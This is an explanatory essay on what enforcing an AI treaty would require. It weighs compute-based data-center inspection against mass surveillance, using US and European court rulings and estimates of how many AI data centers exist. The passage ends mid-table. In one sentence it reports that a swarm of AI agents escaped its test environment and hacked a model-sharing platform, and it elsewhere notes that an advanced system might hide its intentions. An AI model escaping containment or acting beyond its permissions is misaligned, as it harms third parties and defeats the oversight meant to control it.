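# Data-center inspection or mass surveillance: what enforcing an AI treaty would require

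## What is the charge against AI treaties, and what is the reply?

An AI treaty would be an agreement among states to limit how far, or how fast, anyone may develop artificial intelligence. As of December 2026, no such treaty is in force. The strictest proposals set limits on computing power, because developers of the most capable systems need a great deal of it. Critics object that governments could enforce such limits only through a global surveillance state. Defenders reply that enforcement would be more like inspecting an industry, with officials counting chips in a modest number of very large data centers. Both arguments depend on facts about how developers build AI models.

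### Training, inference and why the chips sit together

A modern AI model consists mainly of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, which determine how it turns an input into an output. A computer sets these numbers, starting from random values. It runs the model on examples, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error. It repeats these steps many thousands of times, and the whole computation is called a training run. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, is called inference. The computing power used for either is called compute.

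Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP is a total, like the distance on a car's odometer. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

Simple arithmetic shows why training a frontier model, one of the most capable at its date, takes so many chips. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at training runs of more than 10^26 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of recent years, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, and in practice a training run gets perhaps 40% of that. One H100 would therefore need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or almost 8,000 years, to reach 10^26 FLOP. Thirty thousand of them would need a little over three months. At 700 watts each, those chips draw 21 megawatts, excluding cooling, which is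 roughly the average demand of 17,000 American homes.

The chips also have to work closely together. A model of a trillion numbers, at two bytes per number, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80, so storing the model takes 25 chips, and training needs several times more memory for intermediate results. Each group of chips works on its own share of the examples, and then all the groups combine their corrections before the next step begins. Slow links leave expensive chips idle, so developers have preferred to put the chips in one building or on one campus.

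A few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands to train, and anyone who obtains the model file can copy it. A limit on training therefore applies when developers need the most hardware, before there is a finished model to copy.

The line between training and running AI models is less clear than it used to be. Developers now use trained models to write code, generate training material and do research. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. If he is right, a treaty that counted only training runs would miss part of what drives AI progress.

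### What the proposals would limit, and where governments stand

The most detailed proposal for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a model treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, published in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above a threshold in FLOP and would track AI chips to check that members comply. People could keep using today's AI applications. The draft would also restrict dangerous AI research, which matters for the surveillance question because tracking chips will not reveal research done on a whiteboard.

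Pacing is a milder idea, and it has had much more attention in the second half of 2026. In July, staff at leading AI companies asked in a signed letter for tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time, as Fortune (2026) reported. That same month, a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei cited this incident and AI's growing part in its own development as his two reasons for wanting to slow down. He added that pacing does not mean halting training. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each frontier company, common standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as the difficulty of verifying compliance allows.

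He models the evaluators on bank supervisors. They would sit in offices, read internal documents and follow how a company trains its models. This oversight is very intrusive for a few companies but does not affect the public. However, it depends on a company or a government letting the evaluators in, so verification becomes a problem again once rival states are involved.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favorably, but objected that an industry competing for customers and investors should not police itself, and that Amodei's own company was winning that competition. Amodei has not moved toward a halt since. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it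 first, and proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on AI's self-improvement. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This matters for treaties because how much enforcement a person will accept depends on how bad they expect the alternative to be.

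Governments disagree more than the companies do. On September 23, 2026, the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei asked the Council for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and for systems that would let states assess and verify frontier AI. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks.

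Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered for the United States, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." He also told the Council that fast progress was no reason to pause, according to 尚 and 谭's Chinese-language report for Xinhua, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide on its own controls. China, by contrast, does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasted President Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi Jinping's position.

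Washington and Beijing have agreed on little. During Xi's state visit that same week, the two sides settled on a dialogue about AI risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the November round in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans to share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At home, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. None of these agreements caps compute or requires data-center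 inspections, so the argument over enforcement is about proposals rather than a working system.

### The charge

The charge took shape in 2023, after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking developers to pause their largest training runs for at least six months. The more careful critics worried that a short pause might become indefinite, not that six months would require a police state. Germany, for example, announced a three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and eventually abandoned nuclear power. An AI pause could also outlast its original term if governments required proof of safety before training resumed, since nobody knows how to prove that an advanced system is not hiding its intentions.

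The argument then has two stages, the first of which is about states. If AI can replace human labor, a country that breaks the agreement could become enormously rich, perhaps richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. Governments have failed for decades to get rid of tax havens, where the gain from defecting is far smaller. The critics concluded that to maintain a pause despite that temptation, the world would need very strong global coordination and probably a world government, possibly one that went to war with countries that refused to join.

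The other stage is about cost. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate is that the human brain performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. A person turns thirty after about 10^9 seconds, so a human upbringing takes some 10^24 FLOP, which suggests that developers might one day train a human-level system with that much. On the H100 assumptions above, 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, or around $1.4 million at a rental price of $2 an hour, which thousands of companies could afford.

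Prices also fall. If a treaty made computer hardware eleven times as expensive, and the price of computation kept halving every two to three years, as it has for most of the time since 1945, the price would return to its old level in seven to ten years. Algorithms improve as well. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that in computer vision the compute needed for a given performance halved about every nine months, with wide uncertainty. Such improvements often come from small experiments and published papers. A government could stop them only by policing what researchers write and tell each other, and could stop the cheap training runs that follow only by looking for them everywhere.

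Critics have in mind a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes an imagined world in which any citizen might use a cheap technology to destroy civilization, and everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that streams to monitoring stations.

The two stages support different conclusions, though people on both sides tend to conflate them. A strong incentive to defect is a reason for a strong authority over governments, but not for watching private citizens. The case for watching citizens depends on falling costs, and applies only once training has become cheap enough for small groups. The brain estimate suggests this might eventually be possible, by a method nobody has yet described, but gives no date. The critics restricted their claim to pauses of more than a few decades and called it uncertain. Whether decades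 is the right scale depends on rates of progress, which deserve a closer look than the 2023 debate gave them.

Other critics argued that a treaty would be either too weak to work or too strong to be safe. A realistic pause, they said, would leave some countries out. Developers would move there, or stay at home and rent hardware abroad where no inspector could see it. Companies would build models that fall just outside the legal definition of "frontier". Chip research would probably continue, because so many other industries want better chips, and if performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, the same money buys 16 times as much computation after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. A pause that covered the whole world would avoid these problems, but the institutions needed to run it would raise the risk of a permanent global tyranny, which the critics counted as an existential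 catastrophe in its own right. This argument assumes that there is no usable option between the two, but industrial inspection might be one.

Bostrom returned to the subject in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which lists ways a pause could go wrong. One is that governments create a strong control apparatus to enforce it and the future shifts in a "more totalitarian direction". Another is that a national-security exemption pushes AI work into the military. Bostrom describes each possible side effect in a sentence or two and does not estimate how likely it is, so it would be a mistake to cite the paper as showing that enforcement leads to totalitarianism.

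Another form of the charge doesn't depend on training becoming cheap or on anyone wearing a collar. Even if inspectors look only at chips, a government that can decide which training runs may go ahead can also decide which AI systems exist. As people do more of their thinking and work with AI, this becomes a power over what they are able to do. This objection is more about control than surveillance, and a defense based only on privacy does not answer it, because even a perfectly private inspection system would leave that power intact.

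### The reply, written out as premises

Defenders of a treaty say they want governments to monitor large concentrations of specialized chips, not people's laptops, and that critics are attacking something nobody has proposed. They add that states already control nuclear material and chemical and biological weapons, and that this has not made the world totalitarian. The comparison gives their reply some support, but it assumes that AI chips resemble uranium in the ways that matter. The reply holds only if all of the following are true.

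1. Compute is necessary. Nobody can train a frontier model without a very large amount of it. Better algorithms work against this premise, because a threshold that catches dangerous models today may catch only some of them later.

2. Compute is detectable. A cluster of tens of thousands of chips needs a large building, a heavy power connection and cooling. A few hundred chips need none of these.

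3. Compute is excludable. A chip is a physical object, so a manufacturer can refuse to sell it and a customs officer can seize it. Nobody can do the same with an idea, or with a model once its file has leaked. The premise is weaker for chips already sold and for customers who rent computing time remotely.

4. Compute is quantifiable. The number of chips, multiplied by their top speed and by the time they run, gives a ceiling on the FLOP they can have performed. A thousand H100s running without pause for a year cannot exceed about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a third of the Californian line. An inspector can know this without reading a line of anyone's code. But four such sites that managed to pool their work could in principle pass 10^26 within the year, so a ceiling for each building is informative only if the buildings cannot easily cooperate.

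5. Compute is concentrated. Most of what matters for frontier AI sits in few enough places, and comes from few enough suppliers, for inspectors to cover it.

6. Watching those places is enough. Nothing that the treaty forbids can happen at a dangerous scale outside them. Here the defense is most exposed. Engineers are working on ways to train models over ordinary internet connections, and if they succeed at scale, the obvious next step for an enforcer is to look at more and smaller machines.

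7. Governments would stop there. Officials would have to choose the least intrusive method that works and keep to it. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which defenders cite as evidence that inspectors could check training runs without exposing private data, offers a high-level design and a list of unsolved problems, and Shavit wrote that if those problems prove unsolvable, the design will have to change or promise less. Even a finished design would not oblige a government to prefer it to something cruder.

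The premises about detection, counting and concentration can be tested by measurement now. The premises about necessity and sufficiency are claims about the future, and each could be true in 2026 but false in 2036. The premise about restraint is a claim about institutions. The available evidence on it is the record of other inspection systems and of surveillance powers that governments took for one purpose and used for another.

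## What separates industrial inspection from mass surveillance?

Defenders of an AI treaty promise inspection and critics predict surveillance, but the two sides rarely define either word. Courts in the United States and Europe have had to be more careful. Governments routinely enter factories, mines and restaurants and collect phone records on a huge scale, and judges have spent decades deciding which of these practices are acceptable and why. Their rulings would not bind China, but their reasoning can help assess enforcement measures in any country.

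### When an owner refuses an inspector

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. To search for evidence of a crime, police normally need a warrant, which is a judge's written permission. To get one, they must show probable cause, meaning good reason to expect to find the evidence in that particular place. The rules for city inspectors used to be looser. Under a 1959 precedent, a city could prosecute a householder for refusing to admit a health inspector who had no warrant.

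The US Supreme Court's *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) overturned that rule. In November 1963, an inspector on a routine annual visit to a San Francisco apartment building learned that a tenant named Camara was living on the ground floor, apparently in breach of the building's permit. Camara refused three times to let inspectors in without a warrant, and the city charged him with a crime. The Court held that the city could not prosecute him for refusing. Without a warrant, an occupant cannot know whether the inspection is necessary, how far it may go or whether the inspector is authorized, and a judge can check all of this beforehand.

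Camara also argued that inspectors needed a reason to suspect his home in particular, but the Supreme Court disagreed. Faulty wiring can't be seen from the street, so a city can find it only by inspecting every building. A judge may therefore issue an inspection warrant based on a building's type, the condition of the area or the time since the last inspection. The Court considered these inspections a limited invasion of privacy because housing inspectors check the state of a building and don't look into anyone's personal affairs or gather evidence of a crime.

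On the same day, the Supreme Court extended the warrant requirement to a locked commercial warehouse in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), while adding that officials may reasonably inspect businesses in many more situations than homes. Justice Tom Clark, who dissented in both cases, feared that warrants would cripple the inspection system. He cited the number of inspections cities carried out, including more than 85,000 fire inspections of commercial and industrial buildings in Seattle in 1965. Seattle was not a surveillance state that year, so a large number of inspections is not enough to create one.

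Congress applied this distinction to arms control in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The convention allows international inspectors to visit chemical plants in member states, but the act requires officials to ask an American owner for consent first. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant, similar to the one in Camara's case. Officials must explain to a judge how they selected the site, but they don't have to show that anyone did anything wrong. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site that another country suspects of a violation, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. A foreign government's accusation might not satisfy a judge without evidence.

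An AI treaty could copy this arrangement, but it would have the same weakness. Declared data centers would be easy to inspect, but inspectors would most want to visit secret ones, for which they would probably have the least evidence to support a warrant.

### Industries with less privacy

Some businesses cannot insist on a warrant. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987). On November 17, 1982, five plainclothes police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn under a state law that allowed them to inspect such yards without a warrant. They asked for his license and his record of vehicles, and he had neither. They copied identification numbers from cars and parts, checked them against a police computer, and arrested him for possessing stolen property.

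The Supreme Court upheld the inspection. Someone who enters a "closely regulated" industry knows that officials will check the business and so can expect less privacy. But a warrantless inspection is reasonable only on three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry. Warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, as they were here because stolen parts pass through a junkyard quickly, so inspections must be unannounced. And the law must substitute for a warrant by telling owners to expect inspections for specific purposes and by limiting the inspectors in time, place and scope.

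This inspection was much closer to a criminal investigation than a fire inspection is. Police carried it out, and the law aimed to reduce car theft. They found that a wheelchair and a walker in the yard had been in a stolen vehicle. The Supreme Court did not rule on those two items, but it saw no constitutional problem with a regulatory inspection that also turns up evidence of other crimes. Justice William Brennan warned in dissent that if junkyards counted as closely regulated, few businesses would not. New York's highest court rejected the exception under the state's own constitution in 1992.

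Brennan's fear has not come true so far. In 1978, before the junkyard case, the Supreme Court had already refused to let workplace-safety inspectors enter every business in interstate commerce without a warrant. *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015) concerned a Los Angeles law that required hotels to record each guest's name, address, vehicle, room and method of payment, keep the register for 90 days, and show it to any police officer on demand. A hotel owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The Court struck down the demand by five votes to four because an owner must be able to take an objection to a neutral decision-maker, such as an administrative judge, before facing a penalty. The majority counted only four closely regulated industries in 45 years of rulings: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It said that hotels are not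 intrinsically dangerous, and objected that the city had left the police free to choose which hotels to search and how often.

In *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required for most government inspection*, Little reads the decision as narrowing the exception for closely regulated industries. But the decision protected hotel owners rather than their guests. Hotels still had to keep the registers, and police could still obtain them with a subpoena, a simple form that an officer can issue without probable cause. A procedure that protects a business may do little for the people in its files. The same problem would arise with companies that rent out computing power, since their customer records resemble a hotel register more than an inventory of car parts.

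Whether a large AI data center would count as closely regulated is an open question. In the junkyard case, the Supreme Court repeated an earlier warning that it would be absurd to rule out warrantless inspections of a new and hazardous industry, such as nuclear power, merely because its regulation was recent. That supports counting AI data centers as closely regulated, although the short list of four industries weighs against it. A judge would also have to accept that frontier training is dangerous in itself, which many opponents of a treaty deny.

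### Records that follow people around

The cases about phones concern searches in which officials never enter a building. Prosecutors investigating robberies in and around Detroit obtained location records for Timothy Carpenter's phone from his wireless carriers, with a court order but not a warrant. The records contained 12,898 location points over 127 days, about 101 a day. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that obtaining these records was a search and that the government generally needs a warrant to do so.

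The government had relied on the third-party doctrine, the principle that people lose their expectation of privacy in information they hand to a company. Earlier rulings had applied it to bank records and dialed telephone numbers. The Supreme Court refused to extend it to location records, partly because a phone generates them without its owner doing more than switching it on, and few people can manage without a phone. The quantity of data also mattered, because four months of location points reveal friendships, illnesses and religion, while a single point shows only that a person was near a shop. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory, which Lawfare describes as the idea that data combined over time gives a far more detailed picture. Because carriers kept such records on all their customers, the police could reconstruct the past movements of someone nobody had suspected at the time.

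The latest ruling, the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), concerns a search that began with a place. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which ordered Google to find every phone that had been within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied the data without names. The police then narrowed the list in two steps and ended with three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The Google service had over 500 million users and logged a phone's position about every two minutes. The Court held that obtaining even a short stretch of this data is a search, and left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

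A geofence warrant resembles a site inspection in that it targets a place, but it produces a list of people, most of whom were only passing by. Its use also spread quickly once police knew that it existed. Google received its first such warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. An engineering change stopped the practice, at least for this data. In July 2025 Google moved location histories onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer these warrants. Because the central database is gone, users have this protection whatever the courts decide.

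### Europe's rulings on bulk collection

In 2006, the European Union ordered phone and internet companies to keep the kind of records that American police had found already collected. The directive covered who contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content of messages, and companies had to keep the data for between six months and two years. In Digital Rights Ireland (2014), a case brought by the civil liberties group of that name, the EU's Court of Justice struck the directive down. The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim. But they found that the directive covered practically the entire European population, including people with not even a remote connection to a crime, and that it didn't adequately limit who could see the data or what they could use it for.

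Several governments kept similar national laws. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), the same court held that EU law does not allow "general and indiscriminate" retention of such data to fight crime. It did allow states to order targeted retention, such as retention covering certain groups or areas, if limited to what is strictly necessary. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it made an exception for states facing a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. Such states may order general retention for a limited period, subject to review by a court or an independent body.

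The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court whose judgments also cover Britain, ruled on bulk interception in *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021). The case followed Edward Snowden's disclosures that British intelligence was tapping internet cables in bulk and searching the traffic. The court held that bulk interception can be lawful if safeguards apply at every stage, from the first authorization to the deletion of the data. The British system failed because a government minister approved the warrants instead of an independent body, applications did not describe the types of search terms analysts would use, and analysts could use terms linked to a particular person without prior internal approval.

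The courts might not stop a treaty from turning into surveillance, because their rulings on privacy leave exceptions. Both European courts allow governments to collect data on whole populations for national security, within limits. The US Supreme Court said that its 2018 ruling on phone records did not consider collection involving foreign affairs or national security, and enforcing an AI treaty would involve both of those. A government that believed a rival was secretly close to superintelligence would almost certainly invoke these exceptions, so the legal barriers to surveillance may be weakest in the situation that most worries critics.

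### Six questions for any enforcement measure

Industrial inspection here means checks on the declared facilities or goods of a regulated industry, limited to a stated purpose. Mass surveillance means collecting information on people in general, without a reason to suspect each person. Many programs don't fit either definition neatly, and the rulings suggest six questions for classifying them.

1. Is the target a facility or a person? The answer depends on what the information describes, not on where officials go to get it. A hotel register sits in an office but describes guests.

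2. How many people does the measure cover, and did they do something that brought them under it? A junkyard owner applies for a license. Nobody applies to have a phone company record their movements.

3. Do officials need a reason for suspicion? If not, something else has to limit their choice of whom to check, such as a fixed schedule or a judge who reviews the selection.

4. Does the measure reach homes, personal devices or private messages?

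5. What else do officials learn along the way? Inspecting the wiring in a warehouse reveals little about anyone's life, whereas a location history reveals a great deal.

6. Who may use the information, and for what? Evidence that only a safety agency sees is less dangerous than evidence that goes to police, tax and intelligence services, or that officials may keep indefinitely.

The table applies these questions to American mine inspections, the 2006 European directive, and the reports American banks file about their customers.

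| Question | Mine safety inspection | EU phone-data retention | US bank reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility or person? | Facility | Person | Person, through a regulated business |
| Who is covered? | Mine operators | Practically everyone | Customers who move large sums in cash or seem suspicious; banks monitor the rest to find them |
| Suspicion needed? | No; the law sets a schedule | No | Not for cash reports; yes for others |
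| Homes, devices, messages? | No | Phone locations and contacts, but not content | No |
| What else do officials learn? | Little about private life | Movements, friendships, habits | Income, spending, business ties |
| Who may use it? | Mainly the safety agency | Authorities that each state chose | The Treasury and many law enforcement agencies |

Mining is a clear case of industrial inspection. Federal inspectors visit each underground mine at least four times a year without a warrant or any suspicion of wrongdoing, and this does not worry civil libertarians. A lack of suspicion is therefore not enough to make a program surveillance. It becomes alarming when the target is a person, and more so when the target is everyone. Mine inspectors can also order miners out of a dangerous area. None of the six questions measures this considerable power, because they cover only how much a government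 finds out, so they do not address the objection about control.

The European directive is a clear case of mass surveillance, even though it did not cover the content of communications and police would have looked at only a small part of the data. Companies had to store the records before anyone was under suspicion, and people could avoid being recorded only by giving up phones and the internet.

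Bank reporting is harder to classify. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks must report large cash transactions to the government, even if nothing seems wrong. They must also report transactions that look suspicious, without telling the customer. In fiscal year 2023, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network received around 20 million cash reports and more than 4 million reports of suspicious activity. The government regulates a limited number of licensed firms, as it does with mines. But banks monitor their customers on the government's behalf, and few adults can do without a bank account.

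The US Supreme Court upheld the main bank reporting rules in 1974 and held two years later that customers have no constitutional expectation of privacy in records held by their bank. Its phone rulings left that precedent in place, and in the 2026 case it again described location data as different in kind from bank records because location data reveals much more. That distinction was easier to defend when people paid for most things in cash. A year of card payments now shows where a person eats, which doctors they see and what causes they support, though a bank reports only a fraction of this information to the government.

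How intrusive the system is depends heavily on its reporting threshold. A rule requiring reports of cash transactions above a million dollars would affect few people apart from businesses and criminals, while a threshold of a hundred dollars would cover almost everybody. In the early 1970s regulators set the threshold at $10,000, and it stayed there for the next half century while prices rose roughly sevenfold. The rule therefore came to cover much smaller transactions in real terms, though Congress never voted to widen it. A training threshold fixed in FLOP could similarly come to cover more and smaller developers as the price of computing falls.

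## How many facilities hold the world's AI compute?

Inspectors need a list of sites, and the case for inspection assumes that the list would be short, perhaps a few hundred entries. No complete public list exists. The best substitute comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. In early December 2026, its database covered 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, the power available to the computing equipment alone. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand of 11 GW.

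Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's working AI compute as of December 3, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

The database gives capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100. The comparison uses 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, twice its 16-bit speed. These are the five sites with the most IT power:

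| Site | Owner | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Together they have 28% of the IT power in the database. The other 94 sites average 120 megawatts (MW) each.

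A "data center" here can be a single building or a whole campus. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are near each other, usually less than 10 kilometers apart. An inspector might therefore find several fences and gates at one listed data center.

### Finding and measuring a data center from above

Epoch AI's researchers usually start their search by reading company announcements, news stories, other databases and social media posts. After The New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, they looked through satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by chance, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus.

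Three features distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: rows of cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the walls, backup generators along the sides of the building, and an electrical substation nearby. A warehouse of the same size has trucks and loading bays around its edges instead. Most of these features are visible in images at 50 centimeters per pixel, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, although the small fans on air-cooled chillers require sharper images. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer.

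Permit applications supply some of the information missing from the images. Operators in the United States normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application gives the generators' number and capacity. Operators often buy enough backup power to run the whole site, so these figures roughly indicate its size. They are becoming a less reliable guide at the largest sites, where backup capacity is sometimes far below peak demand.

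Cooling equipment is a better guide, because nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. Epoch AI uses the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate a unit's capacity from its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans. The formula is then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. One building at Google's data center in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

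To estimate the number of chips from power, the researchers divide IT power by what one chip draws, including its share of the servers and network. They often have to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time, and the type greatly affects the estimate of compute. At a Microsoft site in San Antonio, 19 MW supports about 13,000 H100s. A later 28 MW expansion, with a similar number of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, added 32,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*, its entry for a data center in northern China, also gives 32,000, but for a site with 169 MW, apparently because Alibaba uses the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. A megawatt there provides about a sixth of the compute that a megawatt of B300s does.

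Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's predictions fell between 77% and 118% of that figure. Further analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The first range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch had tuned the model using the same reference data. Epoch has also made larger mistakes. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. The method can distinguish a 20 MW site from a 500 MW one, but it could not detect a few thousand extra chips.

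Images are most useful for checking what owners claim. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site, but aerial photographs taken that same April showed 35. After residents complained, the company began removing the extra ones. Outsiders could catch this violation without entering the building because turbines stand outdoors, but a photograph of the roof can't show what the chips inside are computing.

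The same report concludes that satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch or to tracking what happens in them once construction ends. An enforcer would therefore need another way to learn where to look.

### Estimating the total

The missing 54% of compute has several explanations. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, so it has probably overlooked many below 100 MW. With some exceptions, it leaves out facilities that opened before 2024. Some buildings, including Amazon's standard design, have no obvious cooling equipment outside. The Amazon design can still house tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium chips. Permits are often harder to find outside the United States. Most of these gaps concern smaller sites, but the Amazon buildings and some foreign sites could be large.

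The count also depends on how thoroughly people search for facilities. The database opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites that held about 15% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. *Largest AI Data Center* puts coverage at 26% at the end of March 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts it at 44% in September, with 86 sites. Since then, 13 more sites have raised coverage by only two percentage points. The increase is small partly because companies kept installing chips elsewhere, but it is also consistent with the database already including most of the largest sites.

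We can roughly estimate the total by assuming a size for the missing sites. If they are as large on average as the 99 listed ones, the world has 99 ÷ 0.46, or about 215 AI data centers, of which 116 are missing. If they are a tenth as large, ten times as many are needed to hold the same compute, and the total is about 1,260. The table repeats this calculation for both ends of the interval.

| Share of world compute covered | Missing sites as large as listed ones | Missing sites a tenth as large |
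|---|---|---|
| 79% | 125 | 360 |
| 46% | 215 | 1,260 |
| 30% | 330 | 2,410 |

The left-hand column is probably too low, because a search that starts with the largest sites misses smaller ones. A site a tenth the size of the average listed one would be about 16 MW, close to the 17 MW that xAI uses in a shared building in Atlanta, so sites that small do exist. If the missing sites are a third as large as the listed ones, the total is about 450. The listed total is slightly too high for this purpose, since the database includes some sites that are still under construction.

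"A few hundred" is therefore a reasonable guess, but the evidence fits a thousand almost as well. Even a thousand would not be many for a government to inspect, as Seattle's fire inspections show. Governments could also compile a much better list than a nonprofit can, by requiring owners to declare their sites and asking electricity companies which customers draw more than ten megawatts. Neither step would involve collecting information about private individuals.

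### How many sites could train a frontier model alone?

A treaty would not need to treat all of these sites alike, because those that can complete a frontier training run on their own matter most.

The largest training run with a published estimate is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. To finish it in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a developer needs 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If the chips achieve 35% of their top speed, their combined top speed must be 1.65 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is about 84,000 H100-equivalents using 8-bit arithmetic. A run at 16 bits would need about twice as many.

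Globaia (2026), which makes data visualizations, published a September 4 copy of the database. The 86 sites then held 13.9 million H100-equivalents, an average of 162,000 each. At least seven had fewer than 84,000, so at most 79 could host the run. The true number is lower, because a few very large sites raise the average above the size of a typical site. A fair guess is about half of the 86. That would mean around 40 sites worldwide if the sites missing from the database are all too small, and around 100 if they resemble the listed ones.

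We can also set an upper limit on the number of sites that could have hosted the run without guessing how large the missing sites are. If 13.9 million H100-equivalents were 44% of the total, the world had about 32 million in September, with some 18 million of them outside the database. Those 18 million would fill about 210 sites of exactly 84,000 each. Adding the sites in the database that are large enough gives at most about 290 worldwide. If the database covered only 30% of the total, the limit would be about 470, so "a few hundred" is an upper limit for a run of this size.

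But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend has held, the largest run at the end of 2026 would be about 5 × 10^27 FLOP and would need about 840,000 H100-equivalents running for 100 days. Two sites in the database, Colossus 2 and Abilene, have that many, and New Carlisle has slightly fewer.

The answer is very different if the threshold is the 10^26 FLOP in California's SB 53. A training run of that size needs only about 17,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of what the average listed site has.

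| Training run | H100-equivalents needed for 100 days | Sites able to host it alone |
|---|---|---|
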